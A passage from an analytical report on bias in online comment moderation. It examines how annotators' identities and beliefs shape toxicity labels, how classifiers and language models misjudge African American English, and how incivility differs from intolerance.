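The researchers made 80 such comparisons, and 13 were significant at the 0.05 level. Chance would produce about four, so some of the gaps are probably real, but it's hard to know which. They also don form a clear pattern. On posts with slurs and similar words, Perspective's scores were closer to the ratings of people who strongly supported offensive speech. They were also slightly, but not significantly, closer to the ratings of liberals, who had tended to support offensive speech less in the first experiment.

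Sap and colleagues suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as annotators with racist beliefs do. A correlation can't show this, because it measures whether two sets of scores put posts in a similar order, not whether either set is too low. The correlations, 0.29 and 0.17, are also weak. The researchers call this part of their work a pilot, so its results are best treated as preliminary.

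### Average differences between groups

The survey by Kumar and colleagues is much larger. Its 17,280 American participants each rated 20 comments, drawn at random from a collection of comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. The researchers deliberately included many comments that people were likely to disagree about. They estimated how much each trait changes the odds that someone calls a comment at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant. To make the odds easier to read, the last column assumes that the comparison group calls 30% of comments toxic.

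| Trait | Odds, relative to comparison group | Comments called toxic, if comparison group calls 30% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important, compared with not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24, compared with 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Conservative, compared with liberal | 1.02 | no clear difference |
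| Woman, compared with man | 0.95 | no clear difference |
| Has seen others targeted | 0.78 | 25% |

Religion and sexuality made a substantial difference and race a small one. The figure for conservatives is compatible with Sap and colleagues' results, though it looks odd next to them. In the first experiment, conservatives were more lenient towards anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing, and such differences would partly cancel out in a mixed collection of comments.

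Kumar and colleagues also tested whether adjusting Perspective's threshold for different groups would help. With the best single threshold, Perspective matched participants' wishes about what to filter only 37% of the time. Separate thresholds by age raised this to at most 44%, and by religion to 41%. Separate thresholds by politics made no difference, and those by race slightly reduced accuracy. A separate threshold for each person raised accuracy to 68%, which the researchers take as evidence that individual preferences matter more than group membership.

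That conclusion may well be right, but the 68% is weak evidence for it. The researchers chose thresholds by F1 score, which rewards finding unwanted comments, and the shared threshold seems to have flagged almost everything. Its precision of 35% suggests that people wanted to filter roughly a third of the comments. A filter that removed nothing would have been right about two-thirds of the time, almost as often as the personal thresholds were. The researchers also appear to have chosen and tested each person's threshold on the same 20 comments, which makes personal thresholds look better than they would on new comments.

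### The same averages, different comments

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), a study from Google and Jigsaw, shows that groups of annotators can give similar ratings on average but disagree about particular comments. The researchers recruited three groups of Americans: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a comparison group who were neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 news comments from Civil Comments. The researchers chose two-thirds of the comments for their mentions of Black or LGBTQ people.

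African American annotators did not differ significantly from the comparison group in how toxic they found the comments overall. LGBTQ annotators had about 4% higher odds than the comparison group of rating a comment as more toxic. The differences were larger for threats, where the odds were 40% higher for African American annotators and 22% higher for LGBTQ annotators than for the comparison group.

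The average toxicity ratings of the African American and comparison groups, however, were at least one point apart on a four-point scale for 12.4% of the comments. The figure for LGBTQ annotators was almost the same. Where there were such gaps, the comparison group gave the higher rating about half the time. Four of the five people in the comparison group found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ annotators did. Nobody in the comparison group objected to a comment that pointedly noted that a killer was black and his victims white, but all five African American annotators called it toxic.

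These two cases, in which identity could plausibly matter, come from the 100 most extreme disagreements. With five raters on each side, chance alone would produce some wide gaps in both directions. Goyal and colleagues do not report how often two groups with the same identity would differ this much, so we cannot tell how much of the 12.4% comes from identity.

Their other evidence is that 71% of the comments on which the groups differed widely mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the groups agreed exactly. That difference might also reflect the comments more than the annotators. Even without dividing the annotators by identity, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found more than twice as much disagreement on posts that named a social group as on other posts (0.30 against 0.13).

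The choice of annotators affected the classifiers that Goyal and colleagues trained. A model trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels was better than the comparison group's model at recognising harmless sentences containing "gay" or "queer". The model trained on African American annotators' labels was worse with those two words and better with "muslim". Annotators from one minority therefore can't simply replace annotators from another.

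Belonging to the group under discussion does not always make people stricter either. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found a mild tendency to see more hate in posts about one's own group, but in *ModelCitizens* (2025) outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

Political differences can also reverse. Conservatives were the more lenient group when rating Sap and colleagues' anti-Black posts. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues had 109 crowd workers look for hate speech against women in tweets addressed to public figures. When the only choices were hate speech or not, right-leaning workers flagged 42% of the tweets and left-leaning workers flagged 29%.

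The researchers also interviewed nine workers, most of whom put the instructions before their own opinions because they might not get paid otherwise. One said of the people who set the tasks that "they are not looking for my opinion". Sap and colleagues had asked for personal reactions, so their results probably overstate how much beliefs affect labels assigned under detailed rules. That would fit Röttger and colleagues' experiment, in which guidelines greatly increased agreement.

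### Is it the annotator, the group or the comment?

Three papers from 2026 try to settle how much annotators' traits explain their ratings, all using Kumar and colleagues' data along with other datasets. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, are the most sceptical about traits. Their model allows for some people being stricter than others about everything, and for some comments offending almost everybody. They then test whether annotators' traits, more than 300 features of the text, or combinations of the two still help to predict ratings. The model pushes weak or uncertain effects towards zero.

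In two of their four datasets, one about offensiveness and one about hate speech, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself. Most of the effects that remained came from the text, such as the number of hateful words. A few came from combinations of factors. For example, the presence of hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'.

The researchers ran the model on three separate samples of Kumar and colleagues' data. Only two annotator variables had a clear effect in all three: whether the person was comfortable seeing that particular comment, and whether they thought it should be removed. Religion, sexuality and age did not have a clear effect in all three.

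This is weaker evidence against the influence of identity than it seems. Saying that a comment should be removed is nearly the same as calling it toxic, so the answer predicts the toxicity rating without explaining it. Including that answer in the model could also hide the effect of a trait. If religious people rate a comment as toxic for the same reasons that they want it removed, religion will add little to a model that already includes the removal answer. Maurer and colleagues also used only about 16% of the data and describe their approach as conservative, so an effect they did not detect may still exist. Their results do show that traits predict little when researchers ignore what the comment says.

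Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, come closer to the opposite conclusion. They study polarised comments, whose ratings form separate clusters. When ratings form a single cluster, the bars on a chart of them get shorter on both sides of the tallest one. They measure polarisation as the largest rise between neighbouring bars as you move away from the tallest, divided by the tallest bar's height. If ten people's ratings from 1 to 5 give bars of 5, 1, 0, 1 and 3, the largest rise is from 1 to 3, so polarisation is 2/5, or 0.4.

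To find out whether a group helps to explain the clusters, they compare polarisation inside the group with the average for random groups of the same size:

score = (polarisation inside the group − polarisation expected by chance) ÷ (1 − polarisation expected by chance)

They conclude that ethnicity and gender consistently contribute to polarisation. The score for Black annotators was 0.21 in Kumar and colleagues' data, and 0.09 and −0.04 in two sets of ratings of chatbot conversations. In Sap and colleagues' data, ethnicity had no significant effect, but men scored 0.09 and women −0.24.

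The scores are difficult to interpret. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos interpret a positive score to mean that a group differs from the other annotators, and a negative score to mean that the group's members disagree with each other. But their formula gives a positive score to a group that is more divided than chance predicts. The score for Black annotators also changes sign between datasets, and the highest score, 0.53 for transgender annotators, is based on only 31 observations. The analysis suggests that identity is related to polarised ratings, but it doesn't establish a consistent effect.

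The two researchers also found comments that would remain polarised however they divided the annotators. These comments appeared in the datasets with about five or six ratings per comment, but never in those with at least 70. With only five or six ratings, there may be no three people who agree closely, so the result partly reflects the small number of annotators. The researchers estimate that about 20 annotators per comment are enough for reliable results.

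A third way to test whether traits matter is to see if they help a model predict each person's ratings. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) gave a model the text and a combination of traits such as age, race, politics and religion. On Kumar and colleagues' data, it reached an F1 of 0.645, compared with 0.543 for a model that learned each annotator's habits separately without information about traits. They argue that an earlier study by Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit because it considered one trait at a time and had too few ratings per person.

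Zhang and Çöltekin's comparison does not isolate the effect of the annotators' traits. The weaker model had to learn thousands of annotators' habits from about 20 ratings each, while the stronger one could pool everybody's ratings. The study did not include a model that pooled individual ratings but had no information about the annotators. Many of the same people appeared in the training and test data, and a detailed enough profile can identify one person, so the stronger model might have learned how that person rates comments rather than how similar people do.

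The evidence for group differences is good when both the trait and the type of comment are specific, as with racist beliefs and anti-Black posts. There is much less evidence that someone's race or gender predicts their ratings in general. Xu and Jurgens warn against inferring an individual's judgement from a group's average, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) makes a similar point about reclaimed slurs, about which people in the same community disagree.

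### Why a small average difference can matter

The choice of annotators can matter even when the average differences between groups are small. Suppose a site has 1,000 comments, 20 of which contain a coded insult that members of one minority usually recognise. Annotators from that minority call 80% of those 20 comments toxic, while other annotators call 20% of them toxic. Both groups call 10% of the remaining comments toxic.

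Overall, minority annotators call 11.4% of the comments toxic and the others 10.2%. The odds differ by a factor of 1.13, the same as Kumar and colleagues' figure for racial and ethnic minorities. A researcher looking only at that figure would probably conclude that the annotators' backgrounds hardly matter. But for the 20 comments with the insult, the label depends almost entirely on who the annotators are:

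| Five annotators per comment | Chance that the majority calls the coded insult toxic |
|---|---|
| None from the minority | 6% |
| One from the minority | 15% |
| All from the minority | 94% |

If the minority makes up a fifth of the population, a demographically balanced panel has one minority member, and it still misses the insult 85% of the time. Sending the relevant comments to people who are likely to understand them works much better, and both Goyal and colleagues and Maurer and colleagues recommend something similar. But the 80% and 20% are invented, and real differences between groups will often be smaller. Developers also need to find the relevant comments, which is difficult when the insult is coded.

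Balancing annotators by race would do even less to balance their beliefs. In Sap and colleagues' first experiment, being Black correlated at only −0.19 with racist beliefs, so a panel with the right racial mix could still judge anti-Black comments very differently from one week to the next. Balancing by politics would help more, but it would also build disagreement about racism into the labels. A newspaper that has decided to forbid racist comments would probably do better to tell annotators in its instructions what counts as racist.

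## African American English in classifiers and language models

African American English (AAE) has its own grammar. "My bus be taking an hour" means the bus regularly takes an hour, "she at the library" is a complete sentence without "is", and two negatives can express a single negation, as in "ain't nobody". None of these features is rude, but toxicity classifiers often rate posts in AAE as more toxic than similar posts in standard American English.

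### How a model comes to react to a dialect

A classifier can treat a dialect as a sign of toxicity without any information about the author. Suppose that 1,000 training posts contain the word "ass" and annotators labelled 700 of them offensive. A simple model will learn to give posts with that word a score of about 0.7. In African American English, though, "his ass" can just mean "him". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%.

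Suppose a site receives 1,000 harmless comments, 100 of them in AAE. The word appears in 20 of the AAE comments and in 18 of the other 900. The model gives a score of 0.7 to comments with the word and 0.1 to the rest, and the site holds every comment that scores above 0.5.

| Harmless comments | Number | Wrongly held | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In AAE | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| In standard English | 900 | 18 | 2% |
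| All | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

The site uses one threshold for everybody, and its overall error rate looks respectable, but a harmless comment in AAE is ten times as likely to end up in the queue. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would release all 38 comments from the queue, but it would also let through every real insult that the model detected only by that word.

### The 2019 findings

Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. The first had about 25,000 tweets, which its creators found by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech words. The second had about 100,000, some chosen at random and others chosen to include more abuse.

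To infer dialect, the researchers used a program that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built in 2016 from tweets with known locations. It compares a tweet's words with those typical of neighbourhoods where more Black or more white people live, according to the US census. The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the first collection and with "abusive" at 0.36 in the second.

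The table shows how the classifiers performed on tweets outside their training data. "White-aligned" tweets are those whose words are typical of white neighbourhoods.

| Training data and measure | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| First collection: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First collection: wrongly cleared | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Second collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
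| Second collection: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection: wrongly cleared (including spam) | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned tweets, although it wrongly labelled nearly half of the inoffensive AAE tweets offensive. Its accuracy was higher because annotators had labelled 77% of that collection offensive, and presumably an even larger share of its AAE tweets, so "offensive" usually matched their label. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier served AAE speakers better. The classifiers also missed a far larger share of the bad tweets in white-aligned English than in AAE, an error that gets less attention than the false positives.

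In these errors, the classifiers flagged AAE tweets that the annotators had accepted. If the annotators had also labelled harmless AAE tweets as offensive, a classifier that repeated the mistake would count as correct, so the actual false positive rate could be even higher.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five collections, including the same two. They then ran the classifiers on tweets from people whom the same dialect program had identified as writing mostly in language typical of one group. Users of Black-aligned language wrote 1.1 million of these tweets, and users of white-aligned language wrote 14.5 million.

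| Training data | Predicted label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled by two researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Hatebase sample | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Hatebase sample | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Harassment sample | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Larger sample | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Larger sample | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

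The only gap in the opposite direction was for racism in the first collection, where the classifier labelled almost no tweets from either group as racist. Feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled the tweets in the second row, but their labels produced the same kind of gap as everyone else's, so sympathetic annotators are evidently not enough to fix the problem.

Davidson and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way researchers collect posts. Some words on lists like Hatebase's are common in AAE, so searching for them returns many AAE tweets, and the dialect then appears in the training data mostly alongside words that annotators dislike. They also note that 48% of the crowd workers who labelled the larger sample were in Venezuela, and that nobody had checked whether this affected their judgement of American slang.

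### Telling annotators the likely dialect

If annotators misjudge AAE because they do not recognise it, telling them about the dialect should change their labels. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets from the two collections and five judgements per tweet. One group of crowd workers saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect (dialect priming), and a third saw, with the text, a note that the author was probably Black, white or Latino (race priming).

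| AAE tweets rated offensive | Text only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", to the annotator | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| "Yes", to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |

Annotators could also answer "maybe", which the researchers counted as half a yes when they compared the groups. On that scale, both kinds of priming clearly reduced ratings of offence to anyone, but only race priming clearly reduced ratings of offence to the annotators themselves.

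But besides naming the dialect, the instructions told both primed groups that a reclaimed form of the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE. The experiment is therefore at least as much evidence that annotators follow a rule about particular words as that they judge AAE more fairly once they recognise it. A site can still use this finding by putting such a rule in its guidelines.

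Sap and colleagues note that some annotators may also have held back from flagging tweets because they did not want to seem prejudiced. About three-quarters of the annotators were white. The paper reports the effect only for AAE tweets, so annotators might have become more lenient about all tweets. We also do not know how many of the newly accepted tweets were abusive. An insult in AAE can hurt an AAE speaker too, and a note meant to excuse the dialect could make annotators miss it.

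### Dialect, swearing and reclaimed words

These classifiers may be reacting to swearing and slurs, which are more common in the AAE tweets. Davidson and colleagues tried to check this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. They chose the reclaimed form of the n-word, which appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets, and "bitch", which appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%.

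Most of the gaps between Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets containing the n-word, the classifier trained on the Hatebase sample labelled 58% of Black-aligned tweets and 65% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech. The researchers emphasise a gap that grew. The classifier trained on the larger sample was 2.7 times as likely to label a tweet containing "bitch" hateful if it was Black-aligned (7.4% against 2.7%). But that classifier labelled more than 99% of tweets containing either word as hateful or abusive, whichever group's language they resembled. A site that removed both kinds of comment would have treated the two groups' tweets containing these words almost identically.

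This suggests that much of the harm comes from who uses a word, as in the worked example above. But these two words cannot explain most of the overall gap. The classifier trained on the larger sample flagged 28.9% of all Black-aligned tweets and 14.1% of all white-aligned ones as hateful or abusive, a gap of 14.8 percentage points. Tweets containing either word make up about 4% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.7% of the white-aligned ones, so they account for roughly 3.3 of those points. Other swear words probably account for some of the rest.

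Sap and colleagues removed one word at a time from their collections and found that nearly all the correlations between dialect and labels survived. The exception was in the larger collection, where removing the reclaimed n-word lowered the correlation between AAE and "hateful" from 0.14 to 0.05 and slightly raised the correlation between AAE and "abusive". Removing single words can't rule out swearing in general as the explanation, because a tweet without one swear word may contain another.

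Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate AAE grammar from its vocabulary. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated part of the work and confirmed that swear words affect how classifiers judge AAE. The size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words. Any experiment of this kind has the same problem, because no substitute for a swear word leaves everything else about a sentence the same.

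Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, recount the results of HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers. All four models in the original test handled harmless swearing such as "That's a great fucking idea" almost perfectly, but they were right on only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. A model that has seen plenty of friendly swearing can learn that it is harmless, but friendly uses of a slur are rarer in training data and often come from one community.

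Spelling alone can raise a toxicity score. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I can't forget you" and "Cant fuhgit you". Perspective's score rose from 0.04 for the first to 0.24 for the second, and the score from the open-source classifier Detoxify rose from 0.03 to 0.76. This is a single pair that the researchers picked to illustrate the problem, but neither version contains an offensive word, so swearing can't explain the increase.

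### Machine guesses about dialect, and tweets

Nearly all the large comparisons depend on the same program's estimates of dialect. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) includes a sample that shows how rough these estimates can be. The program gave "Smh", internet shorthand for "shaking my head", a 90% probability of being AAE. A tweet celebrating a football championship was among the examples it scored as most likely to be white-aligned language.

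The program's reliance on word frequencies is a more serious problem than random mistakes. If people in Black neighbourhoods used a swear word more often on Twitter, the program would treat it as evidence of AAE. A toxicity classifier would react to the same word, so the two programs' outputs would be correlated even if the classifier used no other feature of the dialect.

Sap and colleagues avoided this circularity in one test by running their classifiers on tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey, 374 of them African American and 3,184 white. The classifier trained on the Hatebase sample gave African Americans' tweets an average probability of being offensive of 20.0%, compared with 13.5% for white people's. This gap is much smaller than the one between inferred dialects (38.7% against 18.5%), but we would expect that anyway, since many African Americans tweet in standard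 English. The comparison also assumes that neither group's tweets are really more offensive on average, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge.

Ghimire used the dialect program to select 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 standard English tweets for an audit of toxic-bert, a widely used open model that its developers trained on comments from one of Jigsaw's competitions. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. The average "identity hate" score was almost nine times as high for AAE, but both scores were very low (0.046 and 0.005). At every threshold except the extremes, the model flagged more of the AAE tweets.

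Ghimire's term for these flags, "false positives", is too strong because the audit assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so most AAE tweets got low scores and a minority of very high ones raised the average. Some of the high-scoring tweets presumably contained real abuse, and others the harmless swearing and reclaimed words that earlier models had also misclassified. The audit shows that the pattern in scores persists in a model people still use, but it doesn't measure how much of the pattern is error.

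Tweets are also a poor sample of news comments. People probably write more casually on Twitter than under a newspaper article, and a newspaper's moderators may already have removed much of the swearing. Resende and colleagues tested three toxicity models and three tools that rate how positive a text is, using tweets, captions of YouTube film reviews and interview transcripts. In each text, they counted expressions listed in a dictionary of Black American speech. Texts with more AAE expressions tended to get worse scores, even after allowing for differences in grammar and general vocabulary, but the effect was weaker in the interviews. The Twitter error rates therefore may not apply to a news site's comments. Even if few of the site's readers write in AAE, those who do may face a high false positive rate.

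### Changing the labels or changing the model

Developers can try to correct the labels before training. One way is dialect priming, but Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the primed labels, so their experiment does not show how much the false positive rate would fall. Another idea is to translate an AAE post into standard English, have someone judge the translation, and give the original the same label. This would remove annotators' reactions to the grammar. It works less well for reclaimed words, because the translator has to make the judgement the label was supposed to record, whether the word is an insult, before choosing an equivalent.

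Another approach keeps the labels and changes the training. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training. The classifier learns to predict the toxicity label while a second program learns to recognise AAE from the classifier's internal representation of the text. Training also rewards the classifier for making the second program fail, which pushes it to discard information about dialect. The researchers report substantially fewer false positives on AAE and very little loss in detecting hate speech.

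If annotators disproportionately labelled harmless AAE posts as offensive, a classifier that corrects their mistakes will score worse on the usual accuracy test, because the test posts carry the same biased labels. A classifier that ignores every word associated with AAE may also miss abuse that uses those words.

Correcting one kind of bias doesn't necessarily reduce another. Resende and colleagues tested the "unbiased" version of Detoxify, which is meant to reduce errors on comments that mention identity groups. It gave "I can't forget you" a toxicity score of 0.02 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.53. Adding harmless sentences about gay people or Muslims to the training data, as Jigsaw did for Perspective, doesn't give a model examples of harmless dialect.

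### Nineteen language models as annotators

A large language model that judges comments from written instructions has still learned from text in which people react to dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

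The experiment used pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard English and one in AAE. The texts were 15 short personal introductions and 20 messages expressing frustration or confrontation. Törnberg made the AAE versions by applying nine features of the dialect, such as habitual "be", missing "is", double negatives and "gon'" for the future. None of these features is a swear word or slur, so the experiment separates dialect from swearing much better than the Twitter studies could.

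The models answered each question yes or no. The gap is the share of yes answers for AAE minus the share for standard English, so a gap of −0.77 means the share was 77 percentage points lower for AAE.

| Question | Texts | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | Introductions | −0.77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | Introductions | −0.69 | 19 of 19 |
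| Hireable | Introductions | −0.31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | Introductions | −0.18 | 16 of 19 |
| Credible message | Introductions | −0.14 | 14 of 19 |
| Attended university | Introductions | −0.06 | 14 of 19 |
| Angry | Messages | +0.15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | Messages | +0.09 | 18 of 19 |

The scale is the same throughout, but tone and toxicity are harder to compare than the table implies, because the models judged tone on friendly introductions and toxicity on confrontational messages. If they called most of the confrontational messages toxic in both dialects, or hardly any, there was little room for a gap between the dialects. There was much more room on tone, where Llama 4 Maverick rated standard English introductions as professional in 94% of its judgements and AAE introductions in none. The 18 models that agreed about toxicity all judged the same 20 messages, so their results are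 not 18 independent confirmations.

It's also debatable how much of the tone gap is an error. Törnberg argues that no linguistic fact justifies it, since AAE is as rule-governed as any other variety. But "professional tone" in America commonly means standard English, and many human annotators would probably answer the same way. The models' answers may therefore accurately reflect a social convention. That convention still disadvantages AAE speakers, and a site that uses the models' answers will enforce it.

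The wording of a question can apparently change the penalty a great deal. The models were 69 points less likely to say that the AAE text came from an educated speaker, but only 6 points less likely to say that its author had attended university. They seem to have judged "educated speaker" by style. Or perhaps they seldom predicted that anyone had attended university, since the introductions don't mention education, and so the gap could not be large.

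Törnberg's texts are constructed, and real AAE writers may use fewer of these features at once. Each request also mixed texts in both dialects, so a model may have marked the AAE texts down partly because it compared them with the others. A site that submits one comment at a time might find smaller gaps between the dialects.

In a second experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in a text. Most gaps were no more than a few points. Names common among Black Americans slightly raised the "hireable" score (+0.03), whereas AAE had lowered it by 31 points. Developers may have trained the models not to discriminate by name, since that is easy to test. Auditors who only swapped names could find almost nothing wrong with a model that heavily penalises dialect.

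### Models that correct the dialect

Language models also tend to continue AAE text in standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 AAE tweets and their machine translations into standard English. Native AAE speakers checked a sample of 2,000. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Double negatives triggered the preference most strongly. A site that offers to polish readers' comments could change their dialect without being asked to.

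All six models assigned higher probability to standard English continuations, even after text in African American English (AAE). But when the models had to choose between two continuations, Gemma 3 chose the AAE one 63% of the time after AAE text. On a later set of tweets, it did so 43% of the time.

For moderation, the more relevant test is whether a model gives the same label to the AAE and standard English versions of a tweet. The researchers asked the models to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and the label changed for 15% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model. Some of these changes were noise, since the two least consistent models, DeepSeek-R1 (a 32-billion-parameter version) and Llama 3.1, often gave different labels even to two AAE versions of the same tweet. When the researchers counted only tweets whose label stayed the same between the AAE versions, 13% to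 48% still got a different label in standard English. These figures measure inconsistency, not whether the AAE version got the more negative label.

The researchers then tried a fix called activation steering, which needs no retraining. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged the difference between these numbers for AAE text and for the same text in standard English. While the model was running, they added a small multiple of that average difference in the four layers that most affected its preference.

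Steering raised the share of AAE texts that the models continued in AAE by 18 to 24 percentage points, for example from 39% to 58% for Phi-4. Choices after standard English text changed by at most three points. Agreement between the sentiment labels for the two dialects also rose, from 0.74 to 0.86 for Phi-4 and from 0.51 to 0.65 for Llama 3.1, but at least 14% of pairs still got different labels. Three native speakers on the research team, who did not know which texts were steered, judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original in 10%.

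These are the best results of any fix the researchers tried, including prompting and further training. They did not test the fix on judgements of toxicity or comment quality, and making a model more willing to write in AAE might not make it judge AAE more fairly. A site also can only steer a model if it can access the model's internal layers, which excludes most commercial services.

### Does ranking cost AAE writers more than filtering?

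Even with the same penalty for dialect, a ranking could do more harm than a filter. Suppose a site receives 1,000 comments, 200 of them in AAE, and the two groups' comments are equally good. A model gives each group quality scores that follow a bell curve, but it scores AAE comments half a standard deviation too low. The site could use the scores either to remove the 50 lowest-scoring comments or to show the 100 highest-scoring comments first.

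| | In AAE (200) | Others (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed, with fair scores | 10 | 40 |
| Removed, with the penalty | 20 | 30 |
| In the top 100, with fair scores | 20 | 80 |
| In the top 100, with the penalty | 9 | 91 |

The filter removes ten more AAE comments than it should, or 5% of all AAE comments. In the ranking, AAE writers lose 11 of the 20 places they should have had at the top, and most readers don't read much past the top. With a penalty of a full standard deviation, they would keep only three. A ranking is also harder to challenge, because people rarely know that their comment should have been higher. When a comment is removed, its writer may notice, and a moderator can restore it.

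Whether the penalty would be larger for quality than for toxicity depends on what the site asks the model to look for. Törnberg's percentages can't be converted directly into standard deviations, and none of the 16 questions was about whether a comment was constructive. The closest was probably whether the message was credible, where the gap (14 points) was not much larger than for toxicity (9 points). A criterion such as "well written" or "articulate", which *The New York Times* looks for, is more like professional tone and could bring a far larger penalty.

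"My bus be taking an hour now" gives the same first-hand evidence about the closed bridge as the standard English version. A model should be less likely to mark the comment down if asked whether it describes a relevant experience than if asked whether it is well expressed. A site could check this before launch by asking AAE speakers to rewrite a few hundred of its comments into AAE and comparing the two versions' scores on each question.

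## Insults, swearing and sarcasm in political argument

Classifiers can mistake dialect for rudeness, but many political comments are in fact rude, and people disagree about how much that matters. Site operators who want to filter "incivility" have to decide whether they object to bad manners or to contempt for other people's rights, because a comment can show one without the other.

### Two meanings of incivility

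Lu, Liang and Masullo (2023), in *User comments as news quality*, distinguish two ways of defining incivility. The first treats it as a breach of ordinary manners, such as name-calling, swearing or typing in capital letters. Rains (2017) takes this approach, defining uncivil comments as those that convey "an unnecessarily disrespectful tone" towards the forum, its participants or its topics. Under the second, which Papacharissi argued for in 2004, speech is uncivil when it disrespects citizens' rights or threatens democracy, and merely impolite speech need not do either.

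Patrícia Rossini, who studies political communication, keeps the word "incivility" for rude or foul language and calls the denial of equal standing "intolerance". The difference shows in four possible comments about the closed bridge:

| Comment | Impolite | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| "The council was wrong to shut the bridge." | No | No |
| "Only an idiot would shut the bridge." | Yes | No |
| "With respect, immigrants should have no say in which bridges we close." | No | Yes |
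| "Shut up about the bridge, you bloody immigrants." | Yes | Yes |

A politeness filter removes the second and fourth comments, and an intolerance filter removes the third and fourth. *Incivility Does Not Exist* (2025) takes the more radical position that people perceive the same insult or ridicule differently in different situations. If so, no list of words or acts could define incivility.

### What readers find uncivil, and what models detect

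In two surveys by Kenski, Coe and Rains, ordinary Americans rated name-calling and vulgarity as more uncivil than the other kinds of uncivil speech tested, which included accusations of lying. According to Lu, Liang and Masullo's *Selective Avoidance* (2022), people also tend to see such personal rudeness as more uncivil than threats to democracy or disrespect for citizens' rights. Most readers therefore seem to use "uncivil" to mean impolite.

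People react differently to swearing and rudeness. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, traditionalists found swearing more offensive than other participants did. Lu and colleagues cite studies in which people's reactions depended on which political side the rudeness came from or was aimed at.

Name-calling is harder to detect than swearing. Sadeque, Rains and colleagues (2019), in *Incivility Detection in Online Comments*, trained models to find both in newspaper comments. Simple models such as logistic regression, which essentially adds up a weight for each word, could not detect name-calling accurately. A short list covers most swear words, but almost any noun can be used as an insult. The word "clowns", for example, is name-calling when it refers to council members but not when it refers to circus performers. Neural models did better, and also made accurate predictions on posts by Russian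 trolls.

Accusations of lying, which those models were not built to detect, are hard to classify for a different reason. "The minister lied about the bridge" could be abuse or an accurate report, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. A moderator can check the article, but a classifier that sees only the comment has to rely on the word "lied".

### The case for filtering rude comments

The best argument for filtering rude comments is that they put other readers off. Lu and colleagues tested this with real Reddit comments on four news stories. They made some of the comments uncivil by adding name-calling, swearing and capital letters. Participants read a story, saw two versions of a five-comment thread, and said which they would be more likely to engage with.

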